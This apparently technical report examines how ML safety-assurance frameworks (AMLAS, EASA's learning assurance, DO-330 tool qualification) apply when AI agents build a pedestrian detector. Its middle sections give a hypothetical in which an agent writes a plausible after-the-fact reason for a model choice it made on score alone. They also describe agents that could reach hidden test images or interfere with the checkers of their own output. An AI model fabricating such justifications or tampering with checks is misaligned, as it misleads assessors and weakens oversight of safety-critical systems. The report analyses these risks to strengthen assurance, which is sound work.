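One classic bound uses the VC dimension, *d*, which measures how flexible a family of models is. It is the largest number of inputs for which the family can reproduce every possible labelling. With *N* training examples, EASA gives the bound as:

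gap < √[ ( *d* · ln(2*N*/*d*) + ln(1/δ) ) / *N* ]

Suppose the detector came from a very simple model family with a VC dimension *d* of 1,000. With its 20,000 development images and 95% confidence, the bound is 0.43, so the detector could score perfectly in training, be wrong 43% of the time on the road, and still satisfy the bound. Lowering the bound to 0.05 would take about 3.5 million images. Real detection networks have millions of weights and a far higher VC dimension. EASA concedes that for large networks such bounds are often too loose unless the applicant has an unreasonable amount of data.

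Galibert and colleagues found a further problem with newer bounds that estimate complexity from the size of the weights. Some of these measures correlate negatively with generalisation, so a model that scores better on them tends to do worse on new data.

EASA's fallback is to derive the bound from the test set, so that it doesn't depend on the model's complexity. Suppose the detector gets 1,410 of 1,500 representative test images right, an accuracy of 0.94. Hoeffding's inequality, a simple bound, supports an accuracy of at least 0.908 at 95% confidence. An exact binomial calculation gives a tighter bound of 0.929, which is still just below the required 0.93. Although the measured accuracy exceeds the requirement, the test doesn't establish at 95% confidence that the detector meets it, so the applicant needs a better model or more test images. The calculation also assumes that the team fixed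 the model before testing it. Cima and colleagues allow teams to evaluate several models on the test set, but only under careful control, because doing so can invalidate the guarantee.

Under LM-14, the applicant checks its promised generalisation bounds against the test data. This is useful because the applicant has to make a prediction before seeing the result.

### Stability and robustness

EASA has two objectives on stability. LM-11 concerns whether the learning algorithm would still produce much the same detector if someone replaced some training images, mislabelled a few or started from different random weights. LM-12 concerns whether a little sensor noise changes the finished model's answers anywhere in the ODD. If a team repeats the training five times and accuracy at dusk ranges from 0.84 to 0.95, the training process is unstable, even if each of the five detectors is stable against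 noise. The team then cannot say with much confidence why the best one is good. Evidence that training is reproducible comes under LM-07.

LM-13 covers robustness in adverse conditions. The test cases include snow and fog, inputs from outside the ODD, and adversarial cases, which testers design to disrupt the model and do not base on any requirement. EASA considers formal methods promising here but notes that they can still check only small neighbourhoods around particular inputs.

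Galibert and colleagues sort the disturbances in images by level: single pixels, the domain, objects, the scene and the whole scenario. Pixel noise is at the first level and a pedestrian stepping out from behind a bus is at the last, and good results on one are little evidence that the detector will handle the other. An assessor can use the list to see which kinds of disturbance a robustness report has left out.

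### From the trained model to the finished system

The applicant starts implementation by freezing the model and removing anything needed only for training. If a later change affects the model's behaviour, such as rounding the weights to save memory, EASA requires the applicant to return to the learning stage and verify it. Under IMP-06 and IMP-08, the applicant then shows that the converted model has kept its properties and runs it on the test set again. Existing standards such as DO-178C cover the surrounding software. The hardware is harder to assure because EASA has no specific guidance for graphics processors, whose internal timing and interference are difficult to predict.

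EASA calls the next step "verification of verification". Reviewers confirm that the ODD was right, that the test set covers it, that every requirement on the constituent has a correct test, and that any discrepancy is explained. The CoDANN projects called this step "independent data and learning verification". It is the main safeguard against running many tests but missing the important ones.

Two further objectives apply throughout. CM-01 requires the applicant to keep everything under configuration management, which includes version control, baselines, change control, reproducibility, problem reports and archiving. EASA specifies that this covers the collected data, the three data sets behind the frozen model and all the tools that transformed the data. The list does not include the 399 rejected detectors. QA-01 requires quality assurance, at the required level of independence, to confirm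 that the team followed its plans or dealt with any departures.

If the applicant can only partly meet the learning objectives, EASA permits an extra layer of protection, such as a monitor that hands over to a conventional backup, to compensate for gaps in learning assurance and explainability. This extra layer cannot replace the safety assessment.

### How the objectives scale

How much an applicant has to do depends on two scales. The first is the assurance level, which is also used in DO-178C. The objectives cover levels D up to A for aircraft and the equivalent SWAL and AL levels for air traffic systems. At each level, EASA marks an objective as to be satisfied with independence, to be satisfied, or left to the applicant's discretion.

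At first, EASA will not accept any ML constituent containing items at levels A or B, or at the air traffic levels SWAL 1 and 2 or AL 1 to 3, because experience is limited and some of the hardest objectives have no accepted means of compliance at those levels. EASA will accept unsupervised learning, where the training data have no labels, only at the lowest level. If a car relied on the pedestrian detector alone, an aviation assessor would probably rate it A or B, since a pedestrian it missed could die. The most detailed guidance available would therefore probably cover the detector only if another system shared the task.

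The second scale is the AI level, which describes how much authority the system has.

| AI level | EASA's description | The detector's equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Human augmentation | Highlights pedestrians on the driver's display |
| 1B | Assistance with decisions and actions | Advises the driver to brake |
| 2A | Cooperation: the system acts within fixed tasks under full human oversight | Brakes by itself while the driver supervises and can override |
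| 2B | Collaboration: human and system share a goal and reassign tasks as they go | Agrees with the driver, as conditions change, who watches for what |
| 3A | The system decides and acts, safeguarded by a human | Drives alone with a remote supervisor |
| 3B | The system decides and acts unsupervised | Drives alone |

Some objectives apply only from level 1B, 2A or 2B upward. EASA stresses that this scale is largely independent of criticality, so a display that only highlights pedestrians could still be safety-critical if drivers come to depend on it. Issue 02 covers only levels 1 and 2 and excludes models that keep learning in service.

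### What is in force and what is still a draft

As of December 2026 EASA has no binding requirements specific to machine learning in aviation. Applicants work with published guidance and drafts:

| Document | Status |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force since 1 August 2024, with obligations phased in |
| Concept Paper Issue 02 (March 2024) | Published guidance, not binding |
| Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 (3 June 2026) | Draft; the comment deadline was 12 August 2026 |
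| NPA 2025-07 (10 November 2025) | Proposed rules; comments closed in March 2026 |
| Second proposal, for individual aviation domains | To follow |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft industry standard, due 31 December 2026 |

EASA applies its guidance despite the lack of rules. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that it writes the objectives into individual projects through Special Conditions and Certification Review Items, so an applicant can be required to meet them even though the guidance itself is not formally binding. The FAA started instead with a single low-risk product, a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. Collins Aerospace built it at level D, and the FAA agreed with the company on what evidence would be enough. This shows that regulators can approve evidence for a neural network, though for a function where an error does little harm.

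NPA 2025-07 contains EASA's first proposed rules on AI. EASA describes it as detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness that respond to the AI Act's requirements. It covers levels 1 and 2 and both supervised and unsupervised learning, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September 2026 that EASA had not yet responded to comments on the proposal. A second proposal will adapt the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

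Besides reinforcement learning, Proposed Issue 03 adds symbolic AI, which reasons over explicitly stated knowledge, and level 3 AI. EASA calls it the last concept paper planned under its current AI roadmap. According to mefby's summary, it keeps the W-shaped process and adds a credit for "net safety benefit". If an AI system demonstrably makes operations safer overall, EASA could lower its required assurance level by one step, within limits. Issue 02 allows no such reduction for items inside an ML constituent. If the credit survives consultation, assessors will have to decide how much evidence of benefit justifies less evidence of assurance, and developers will have an incentive to overestimate the benefit.

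EASA also expects organisations to qualify an AI-based tool when they rely on its output without full, independent verification. This policy is directly relevant to development agents.

The industry standard that should supply much of the practical detail is late. A joint committee of the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE has worked on it since 2019. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target and reported about 1,800 comments from the first ballot. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the standard as a draft, due on 31 December, and a companion report on reinforcement learning was due by June 2027.

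The lifecycle in the 2025 draft starts with the usual analysis of what could go wrong if each function failed. System engineers then allocate requirements on performance, data quality and process to an ML constituent, which the draft treats as a single unit for assurance. The team applies the new learning objectives inside that unit, while existing aviation standards continue to apply outside it. The first issue of the standard covers only offline supervised learning, up to level C in aircraft and SWAL 2 or AL 3 in air traffic systems. The air traffic limit is a step higher than EASA's initial limit, so a supplier could follow the standard and still have a product that EASA will not yet consider.

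SAE International and EUROCAE also state that a deployed model is simply software, either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified, and that safety in machine learning is "synonymous with performance at thresholds". This view is convenient for certification, but it fits poorly with Paterson and colleagues' warning against relying on a single threshold.

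## Which steps presume a human developer

Neither AMLAS nor EASA's learning assurance explicitly requires a person to develop the component, but some of the evidence in both supports its claim only if a person with certain qualities produced it. An assessor can identify this evidence by checking whether each piece would support its claim equally well if an agent had done the work. Measurements of the detector's position errors on the car's own processor would, but a written reason for choosing one network over another might not.

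The two frameworks rely on four presumptions about people:

- **Domain knowledge:** someone who understands roads and pedestrians wrote the requirement.
- **Recorded reasons:** someone had a reason for each choice and wrote it down.
- **Unseen data:** someone built the model without seeing the hidden images.
- **Separate checker:** someone competent, from outside the development team, did the checking.

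### Domain knowledge and the standing to accept a risk

Hawkins and colleagues expect domain experts to supply the vehicle's safety requirements unless regulations already do. They name expert review as one of two common ways to validate the ML safety requirements, and they let developers choose a type of model from "expert knowledge and previous experience". Under objective DA-07, EASA expects "appropriate subject matter experts" to review the parameters and ranges of the operational design domain. Some of these experts should know how to integrate the system and others how to develop the constituent. If an agent did all the development, the company may have no expert in developing the constituent.

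An agent may well know more about pedestrian accidents than any single engineer, but this is hard to verify. An assessor can judge an engineer from qualifications, past projects and answers to awkward questions. An agent has no comparable record, and the company may have replaced the AI model behind it since the last project.

Experts also contribute judgement as well as knowledge. Somebody has to decide how many missed pedestrians are acceptable, and Hawkins and colleagues list three sources for that decision, which are an existing system to compare with, existing standards, and the views of stakeholders. An agent can research the system and the standards, but it can't be a stakeholder. They also point out that society has often left such judgements to an accountable human, such as a qualified driver. With machine learning, domain experts and ML developers typically make the judgement together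 at the design stage instead. If an agent fills both roles, no accountable person makes it.

### Unseen data and a separate checker

Hawkins and colleagues say the people who collect verification data need a "different mindset" from developers. Developers try to create a model that works, while verifiers look for realistic ways it could fail. Among people, that difference comes partly from their jobs, since finding a fault is a success for a verifier but means more work for a developer. A company can instruct an agent to look for faults, but if the same AI model also built the detector, the instruction may not change what the model overlooks.

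The rule about hiding the data also relies on how people usually behave. Keeping a team out of one folder usually works because people don't come across 1,500 images by accident, but an agent searching the company's storage for useful training data might find them.

For more critical models, AMLAS's Note 31 suggests independence "between the development and verification engineers at the team or organisational levels". EASA defines independence in assurance as the "separation of responsibilities that assures the accomplishment of objective evaluation", and gives the example that the developer of a requirement should not be the only one to validate it. A company can give two agents separate tasks, but neither agent bears responsibility in the usual sense, because neither can lose a licence for approving a bad detector.

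For the safety assessment of aircraft functions, EASA defines independence differently, as something that makes "common mode errors", in which one cause makes two things fail together, less likely. This definition fits agents much better, since the main worry about an AI verifier is that it shares a flaw with the AI developer. But EASA applies it to the aircraft's functions and items, not to whoever checks them.

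### Which demands for a person are explicit

AMLAS marks its requirements with "shall", so they are fairly easy to distinguish from the drafters' habits. The sentence about expert knowledge uses "may", the one about mindset uses "requires" but not "shall", and the team and organisational levels appear only in a note. None of the "shall" statements, including those on the development log and independent verification, requires a person to carry out a development step.

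EASA addresses its objectives to the applicant and leaves open who or what does the work. Human roles appear in the suggested ways to meet the objectives, such as the subject matter experts for DA-07. To prevent designs that lead pilots and other end users into mistakes, the design process should involve at least a "data scientist, domain experts, ethicists and user experience designers". This is the most explicit list of human roles in Issue 02. It calls for people, though an applicant could propose a different way to comply.

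In some steps, an agent could not sensibly replace the person. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that testing whether a model is interpretable may need a human evaluation, such as showing clinicians the image maps from an eye-disease system without the diagnosis. An agent could build the system and run the trial, but the trial would still need clinicians to show that they understand the maps. Likewise, testing a display that highlights pedestrians to a driver would need drivers.

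The habit of assuming a human developer still matters, because drafters don't write checks for things they take for granted. Hawkins and colleagues pictured a developer who had reasons for their decisions, so they had little cause to require that the reasons in a log be the developer's actual reasons.

### The audit, stage by stage

The verdicts in the table assume that an agent does each stage's work and that nobody compensates for this. "Unaffected" means an assessor can learn as much from the evidence as before, and "weakened" means they can learn less. "Empty" means the document can be complete and still give the assessor no information about the claim it is meant to support.

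| AMLAS stage | EASA counterpart | Presumption | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | DA-02, DA-07 | Domain knowledge | Weakened: AMLAS leaves the check on the allocated requirements to the vehicle's safety case |
| 2. ML safety requirements | DA-02 to DA-09 | Domain knowledge | Weakened: simulation results keep their meaning, but an agent's review of its own requirements adds little |
| 3. Data management | DA-04, DM-01 to DM-07 | Domain knowledge; recorded reasons | Weakened: image counts and file histories keep their meaning, but reasons for discarding images may not |
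| 4. Model learning (test results) | LM-05 to LM-07 | Unseen data | Unaffected, if the internal test images stayed out of training |
| 4. Model learning (development log) | LM-01, LM-02 | Recorded reasons | Empty where the agent wrote the reasons after the choice |
| 5. Model verification | LM-08 to LM-16, DM-08 | Unseen data; separate checker | Weakened, and empty if the verification images reached the agent |
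| 6. Deployment | IMP-01 to IMP-12, DA-10 | Domain knowledge | Unaffected for tests on the real car; weakened for the list of predicted errors |

Most of the evidence AMLAS calls for would still be usable in some form if an AI agent built the component. An AMLAS team produces 17 artefacts besides the argument diagrams, and only four mainly record someone's reasoning: the justification of the data requirements, the data generation log, the model development log and the verification log. The rest are requirements, data sets, results and the model itself, which an assessor can at least partly examine without knowing who made them.

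Labelling also presumes human involvement, though less obviously. In one AMLAS example, a system that detects bush fires from satellite images, at least three users agree on each label. If three runs of one AI model agree on a label, the assessor may effectively have only one opinion. Using different models may not fix this, since a study cited by Tan found substantially correlated errors across more than 350 language models.

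### How a complete log can lose its value

Suppose the agent trains its 400 detectors, finds that 31 meet every requirement, and picks the one with the best accuracy on the 2,000 internal test images. That network has 34 layers and scores 0.961. The best network with 18 layers scored 0.958, which is six images fewer. At the end of the project an engineer tells the agent to produce the model development log, and it writes:

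*The 34-layer network was selected because deeper networks detect small, distant pedestrians more reliably. This improves accuracy at 50 metres.*

The entry records the decision, justifies it and explains its effect on performance, which is all AMLAS requires. But the agent never compared the two networks on distant pedestrians. It chose the network with the higher score, and a gap of six images in 2,000 could easily be due to chance. If the 18-layer network had scored higher, the agent could have argued just as plausibly that a shallower network is less likely to overfit 20,000 images.

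A convincing reason for a choice is evidence that the choice is sound only if unsound choices are less likely to come with one. Suppose that half of a developer's key choices are sound. If the developer is an engineer who can give a convincing reason for 90% of the sound choices and 40% of the unsound ones, reading such a reason should raise an assessor's probability that the choice is sound from 50% to 69%. If the developer is an agent that can write a convincing reason for 98% of its choices, sound and unsound alike, the probability stays at 50%. These percentages are illustrative, and somebody would have to measure the real ones for a given agent.

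The assessor may believe the log anyway. Tan cites a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which an AI's explanations made people more likely to accept its recommendations, whether or not these were correct. The participants were not safety assessors, but a log full of fluent explanations seems likely to have a similar effect on assessors.

An assessor also uses the log to judge decisions that are not in it. Building a detector takes thousands of small decisions, and the log might cover 40. If an engineer had good reasons for those 40, the engineer was probably careful with the rest. This inference is weaker when an agent wrote the reasons afterwards, because good reasons then mainly show that the agent writes well.

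Engineers invent reasons after the fact too, and many real logs probably contain such reasons. Recording reasons before the results are known helps protect a log against this, whoever writes it. If the developer writes down before the search that deeper networks should miss fewer distant pedestrians, and says how to measure this, the results can contradict the prediction. AMLAS does not specify when to write the entries. EASA does better, because under LM-02 the applicant records its main choices before training. In its guidance on whether data are representative, EASA also warns against "a posteriori justification" and advises applicants to set the requirements for a method before choosing it. An agent can follow the same rule, provided that someone can confirm when it wrote each entry.

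### EASA's provisions on organisations and competence

AMLAS has no requirements on staff competence. EASA covers the subject in a separate part of Issue 02, which contains eight provisions for organisations (ORG-01 to ORG-08). The first is a general instruction to review the organisation's processes and adapt them to AI. Others require an ethics review board, a way for outsiders to report risks, and AI-based systems that internal and external parties can audit.

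The provisions on competence concern people who work with the finished system. ORG-07 asks organisations to adapt their training for users and end users, and ORG-08 covers the licences of end users, such as pilots. EASA defines a user as a person who supports or maintains the product, which includes software professionals. It also wants everyone involved in design, production and operation to be informed about the basic concepts of AI, human factors, safety management and other subjects relevant to "the individual post". This awareness training extends to top management and the regulators' own inspectors.

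None of this sets a standard for the skill of whoever trains the model. EASA leaves that to its existing approval of design organisations, the companies it permits to design aircraft and their parts. It expects these companies to update their processes for competence, record keeping and the supervision of suppliers. The competence processes are hard to apply to a development agent, which has no post and takes no training courses. Supplier supervision may fit best, because the agent usually comes from an outside AI company, but that company will rarely know anything about pedestrian detection.

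A company could therefore meet all eight provisions while nobody on its staff understands why the detector has its architecture. EASA addresses a similar problem for users and end users in Objective ET-08, which has the applicant assess whether the AI system will erode their skills and use training to prevent this. Engineers who hand development over to agents may lose skills in the same way, but ET-08 doesn't clearly cover them.

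The proposed rules, NPA 2025-07, might close some of this gap. Halldale's article *Navigating the Runway* reports that EASA lists developing expertise in industry and the authorities among the proposal's key elements. It also quotes a flight school's head of training, who points out that Article 4 of the EU AI Act already requires staff to have sufficient AI literacy. General literacy would help an engineer distrust the log entry about the 34 layers, but it wouldn't supply the missing reason.

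### Whether the road-vehicle standard differs

The detector is for a car, so the closest standard is ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification on safety and AI in road vehicles. It builds on ISO 21448 and on ISO 26262, the main automotive standard for hazards caused by malfunctions. ISO 26262 describes its checkers as people. It requires organisations to ensure that the people who work on safety are competent. For the most important reviews, it grades independence by whether the reviewer is a different person, or from a different team, or from a different department or organisation. It isn't obvious how these grades would apply to an agent, which has no line manager.

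Like AMLAS, ISO/PAS 8800 calls for an assurance argument that draws on evidence about data and development, so the same presumptions about domain knowledge and recorded reasons probably apply. ISO/PAS 8800 also addresses confidence in the tools that developers use to build AI models, but this would help only if an agent counts as such a tool.

### Are the frameworks neutral about who does the work?

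Someone could object that this audit finds a problem where none exists, because the frameworks specify what the evidence must show and leave the choice of developer open. In September 2026 EASA gave aviation authorities a list of questions to put to applicants, covering how they selected, labelled and protected the data and how they verified the model, but not who or what developed it.

The frameworks also already allow much automation. EASA permits automated labelling and automated pipelines that build and test models, and it warns of labelling errors "especially" where people label by hand. Hawkins and colleagues accept data from simulators, though a simulator might need its own approval, similar to tool qualification.

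The best argument for neutrality between human and AI developers comes from Tan, whose automatic checks on the wing spar would give the same result whoever wrote the program. Tan also notes that a person's recorded approval doesn't show that the product is correct, and that even experts rely too much on automation. If human approval is such weak evidence, losing it might not matter much.

This argument is right about everything marked "unaffected" in the table. An accuracy of 0.94 on properly hidden, representative images means the same whether an engineer or an agent trained the detector. An agent may well make fewer labelling mistakes than a tired person.

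The automation that EASA accepts mostly carries out decisions that people have made, such as training a network that an engineer specified. EASA also says in a footnote that not every step can be fully automated, and gives feature engineering and data labelling as examples. This was a reasonable view in March 2024, and it shows that the drafters pictured a person somewhere in the process. Development agents can now attempt both steps and can also choose the network.

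Tan's checks also start from a written threshold, such as the accuracy of 0.93. Somebody has to approve that threshold, and Tan describes the approval as a recorded act, not a proof that the threshold captures what people meant. The checks can't reveal that the requirement overlooked people in wheelchairs, because noticing that takes domain knowledge. The frameworks therefore stop being neutral about who the developer is at the point where they have the least product evidence. If a person's approval is weak evidence, that is a reason to ask for better evidence, and an agent's unsupported explanation is not better evidence.

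The neutral reading also allows classing the agent as a tool and applying the existing rules for tools. Under EASA's policy on AI-based tools, the agent would then need to be qualified, because nobody can fully verify the detector it builds.

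## Deciding whether a development agent must be qualified as a tool

Aircraft software teams already decide whether ordinary software tools must be qualified. If a tool does work that DO-178C requires and nobody checks its output, the team must first qualify it by showing that it can be relied on. DO-330 (ED-215 in Europe), published with DO-178C in 2011, contains the rules.

### How DO-330 works

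Pothon (2013) explains in *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document* that the drafting committee thought automated tools could be more reliable than people at some kinds of analysis, and wanted to encourage their use provided that a tool was at least as dependable as the manual work it replaced. The committee also kept DO-330 independent of aviation, so another industry can adopt it by defining its own rules for which tools need qualification and how strictly to qualify them. Carmakers have a separate scheme in ISO 26262, which likewise considers what errors a tool could introduce or miss and whether later steps would catch them.

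DO-178C sorts tools by the damage a faulty one could do:

- **Criterion 1:** the tool's output becomes part of the flying software, so the tool could insert an error.
- **Criterion 2:** the tool could miss an error, and the team also uses its results to justify dropping or reducing some other check.
- **Criterion 3:** the tool could miss an error, but the team claims credit only for the job the tool does, such as checking source code against a coding standard.

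The criterion and the software's level together give a tool qualification level (TQL), from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5. Rapita Systems, which sells verification tools, and Pothon describe the combinations:

| | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion 1 | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Criterion 2 | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Criterion 3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

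At TQL-5, the tool's user does the qualification work. The user writes down what the tool must do, installs it where the team will use it, tests that it meets those requirements there, and checks whether any known faults matter for the job. The company that made the tool doesn't have to supply anything.

At TQL-4, someone must also supply requirements describing every function of the tool, details of its architecture, and evidence that the tool complies. At the stricter levels, the tool's developer must produce plans, designs, code and tests, much as for airborne software. Pothon compares the effort of qualifying a code generator to that of developing the software itself.

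Engineers qualify a tool for use on one system. They can reuse the evidence unchanged on another project only if the tool's version, operational requirements and environment are the same and the new project does not need a stricter qualification level.

### Tool, developer or neither

The applicant has to decide early whether an agent needs qualification, because the plan it and the authority agree on states which tools need qualification, at what level and why. An agent that labels images or writes training code seems to fit the definition quoted in O'Reilly's *DO-330 and Software Tool Qualification*, which covers any program used to help with development, transformation, testing or analysis.

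The alternative is to call the agent a developer. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (July 2024) rejects this in its principle of treating AI "as an algorithm or computer, not as a human", because personifying it blurs who is responsible. Companies are responsible for their products and for showing compliance, however they created the evidence.

Treating the agent like a developer means, in practice, verifying its work. Nobody qualifies engineers under DO-330; they make mistakes, and their colleagues check what they produce. A company could do the same with an agent, which amounts to using an unqualified tool and checking all its output. Whether the agent is called a developer or a tool therefore matters less than whether somebody checks everything.

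Some of the agent's work fits neither description well. Pothon sums up what qualification shows about a code generator as "What is in the model is in the code". The generator follows translation rules, and engineers can verify each one. There is no such rule for checking an agent's decision to discard a batch of night images. Qualification can't show whether that decision is right, so a named person has to take responsibility for it.

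### What regulators have published about AI-based tools

In its September 2026 paper for the Asia-Pacific directors general of civil aviation, EASA proposes a "domain-specific, risk-based filter" for tool qualification. Under this filter, full, independent verification of a tool's output may make qualification unnecessary. Otherwise, if safety-related work relies on the tool, the level of qualification should match the risk.

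This resembles the logic of DO-330 but is broader, since it covers any tool an approved organisation uses, not only tools for developing software. But the paper is a contribution to international discussion and has no legal force. It also doesn't define "fully". If a company checks 500 of the detector's 20,000 training labels, it has verified only a sample, so on a plain reading the labeller would still need qualification.

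Detailed rules will probably come separately. *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a presentation by Waller, EASA's representative in Southeast Asia, shows AI-based tools as a separate strand of work for 2024 to 2027, alongside the rulemaking and the concept paper. EASA's summary of NPA 2025-07 and its announcement of the June 2026 concept paper do not mention development tools. According to 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, an article on a drone regulation site, the NPA's scope excludes AI verification tools that work without independent human checks. If so, an applicant could not use the proposed specifications to justify an AI tester whose work no person independently checks.

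The FAA is more explicit about development. Its roadmap mentions using AI to generate other AI models, label data and draft certification documents. It says DO-330 might be extended, and it scheduled two draft policies for late 2024. One would tell applicants to disclose early that they use AI in their systems or documents, and the other would list considerations for AI used in developing airborne equipment. *BWB and AI* (2026), a blog post by the consultancy JDA Solutions, says the FAA still has no rule or advisory circular for assessing AI-based aircraft design, so an applicant has to negotiate.

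Outside aviation, ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026) lists a draft standard, ISO 22440, with an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools.

### Four agents that build the detector

Suppose four agents share the work on the pedestrian detector, and a radar also detects pedestrians, so an aviation assessor would put the detector at level C. The table applies DO-178C's criteria by analogy, because they were not written for such agents.

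| Agent | Nearest criterion | Level | What could replace qualification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeller | 1 for training images; 2 or 3 for test images | TQL-3; TQL-5 | A person checks every label |
| Training-code writer | 1 | TQL-3 | Independent review of the code and data, plus verification of the frozen model |
| Candidate selector | 1 | TQL-3 | Someone recomputes the scores, and a person approves the trade-off |
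| Test writer | 3, or 2 if its tests replace another check | TQL-5 | Review of every test and its expected result |

The labeller is riskiest when it labels both the training and the test images. If it never marks people in wheelchairs, the detector learns to ignore them, and those misses count as correct in the test. Checking every label is practical, since one person could review all 23,500 images in about 65 hours at ten seconds each. The reviewer should label some images before seeing the agent's answers, because people tend to accept what an automated system proposes.

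The training code never runs in the car, but a mistake in it can affect the model's weights. A reviewer can look for common errors, such as test images in the training folder or a resizing step that differs from the one in the car. Under EASA's learning assurance, an applicant has to qualify the training environment only if the applicant claims credit for it, and the same reasoning could apply to the agent that writes the code. Without that credit, the assurance argument has to rest on tests of the frozen model. If the agent also writes the resizing code that runs in the car, that code is ordinary onboard software and needs the usual reviews and tests, whoever wrote it.

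A selector that ranks 400 candidates by a fixed formula doesn't need to be an agent, because a short script can do the ranking and an engineer can check the script by hand. A person still needs to approve any trade-off between overall accuracy and the number of people missed after dark.

Pothon gives a close precedent for the test writer, a tool that turns test cases into test procedures. Such a tool falls under criterion 3, so it needs only TQL-5. That lenient level makes sense for conventional software because DO-178C requires several layers of verification, and another layer may catch what the tool misses. A neural network goes through fewer layers of verification, since no reviewer can check its weights against a design. An assessor therefore has good reason to be stricter with the detector's test writer than the level in the table would require.

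All four agents may run on the same language model. DO-330 allows engineers to qualify a tool's functions at different levels only if safeguards stop the less strictly qualified functions from affecting the others. A company that wants TQL-5 for the test writer and TQL-3 for the labeller would have to show that the test writer cannot affect the labeller. Giving the two agents separate instructions would hardly be enough if both can edit the same files.

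### Why a general-purpose model is hard to qualify

FAS (2020), a paper from the Forum for Aeronautical Software, notes that the user's requirements for a tool must be complete, accurate, verifiable and consistent. This is feasible for a narrow job. For example, a company could require the labeller to draw a box around every person taller than 20 pixels in images from the car's camera, and test it against careful human labels. From TQL-4 upwards, though, the requirements must describe everything the tool does, and nobody can write that list for a general-purpose language model. The requirements must also describe how the tool can fail and how it should respond, so that it doesn't produce wrong output. A language model can fail by giving a plausible wrong answer with no sign of an error.

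Engineers also learn little from testing a tool unless its inputs in use resemble those in the test. An agent's inputs include its instructions, the files it opens and its own earlier output. Two runs of the same task can therefore diverge after the first few steps, even with identical instructions.

When a tool changes, its user has to work out which evidence the change affects, but a company that rents a model from an AI provider may know only that the provider has replaced it. DO-330 allows a record of successful use to support a move from TQL-5 to TQL-4. An agent could build up such a record quickly, but each new version of the agent would weaken it.

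None of this shows that agents are worse than people. The FAA suggests that language models may eventually automate software testing and requirements tracing with more assurance than manual work, although it warns that they can invent material. A fair comparison of the labeller with human labellers would be useful evidence at TQL-5. The difficulty is greatest at TQL-3, the level that most of the agents' building work would need.

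One way around the problem is to leave the agent unqualified and qualify whatever checks its output. According to Pothon, DO-330's supporting material sets out several considerations for this arrangement:

- The checker has to cover every verification objective that applies to the output.
- A single error must not affect both tools.
- The unqualified tool must not interfere with the checker, which an agent with write access to the test scripts could easily do.

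In a 2017 study for NASA, Wagner and Cofer examined a similar idea for mathematical verification tools, in which the complex tool produces a proof and engineers qualify only a separate program that checks the proof.

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used a language model as the unqualified tool. It wrote Java controllers for three robots, three formal verifiers checked models extracted from the code, and each failure became an instruction for the next attempt. All 15 runs with this feedback ended with fully verified code, compared with none of 30 single attempts. In an approval, the burden of qualification would shift to the verifiers and to the software that extracts the models from the code. The method also suits controllers of a few hundred lines, where engineers can write down the correct behaviour, which they cannot do for pedestrian detection.

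### An acceptance rule for each unit of work

Tan proposes a framework in which the rule attaches to the work instead of the tool. Engineers split a workflow into units small enough for one rule to fit each, and first ask whether AI should take part in a unit at all. The rules fall into five types:

| Type | How a result gets accepted | What this guarantees | Possible use for the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
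| A | A deterministic checker passes the AI's output | Every accepted output meets the written check, if the checker is sound | Confirming that no test image is in the training set |
| B | The output scores above a threshold that engineers calibrated on a reviewed sample | A limit on the error rate among accepted outputs, at a stated confidence | Labels |
| C | An authorised person accepts the AI's draft, or produces the result with AI advice | A named person took the decision | Choosing among the 31 suitable candidates |
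| D | An established tool does the work without AI | The established method stays in use | Calculating accuracy |
| E | People do the work without AI | No AI output contributed | Deciding how many missed pedestrians are acceptable |

Each unit's guarantee also depends on a list of conditions. Until engineers have evidence for all of them, the unit is not ready, and the company keeps using its existing process.

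Type A avoids most of the problems of qualification because its guarantee doesn't depend on how the AI behaves. If a provider replaces the model, a sound checker will still reject bad output. Type B requires measuring how often the agent is wrong. To claim with 95% confidence that at most 1% of accepted labels are wrong, an engineer would need to review 299 accepted labels and find no errors. If the threshold accepts 80% of images, that means reviewing about 374 in total, and a single wrong label among the 299 would raise the limit to about 1.6%. The claim holds only for that version of the agent and that population of images. Even then, up to 160 of the 16,000 accepted training labels could be wrong, and all 160 could be on images of people in wheelchairs.

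Tan tried the framework on the wing spar, dividing the structural analysis into 17 units and fixing the rules before the run. The AI-written geometry program was classed as Type A, while established tools did the calculations and people accepted the AI's drafts. Stress criteria that lacked the planned evidence went to an engineer, as the rules required. This is encouraging, because teams are most tempted to bend a rule when a result looks favourable.

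Tan does not claim that the case shows certification, structural safety, higher productivity or a dependable overall workflow. Tan both created the framework and ran the case, and one program passing 23 checks at the first attempt is little evidence of how often such programs pass. The study included no Type B unit, the type the labeller would most need. Tan also does not define a way to combine the guarantees of separate units. Even if the detector's labels, code, selection and tests each passed their own rule, the safety case would still have to argue that together they produce a detector that finds pedestrians.

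## Setting requirements for the component and its data

Most of the acceptance rules in Tan's framework compare an agent's output with a written requirement, and so does every test of the finished detector. If the requirement is wrong, an agent can fully meet it and still build a dangerous detector. Agents can draft much of the requirements text, but requirements probably deserve more human attention than any later step.

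### From a hazard to a number

Engineers start from an event that could hurt someone and work down to a figure that developers can test. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, notes that current aviation guidance does not explain how to do this for a learned component. Pai's example is an aircraft system that warns pilots taxiing towards a "No Entry" sign. Losing the warning counts as a minor failure because the pilot should see the sign anyway, so the safety assessment tolerates it once in 1,000 flight hours. Pai then uses a fault tree, which traces how small failures combine into a larger one, to limit failures caused by missed signs to 4 flights in 10,000. An average flight passes two signs, so the limit for each sign is 2 in 10,000.

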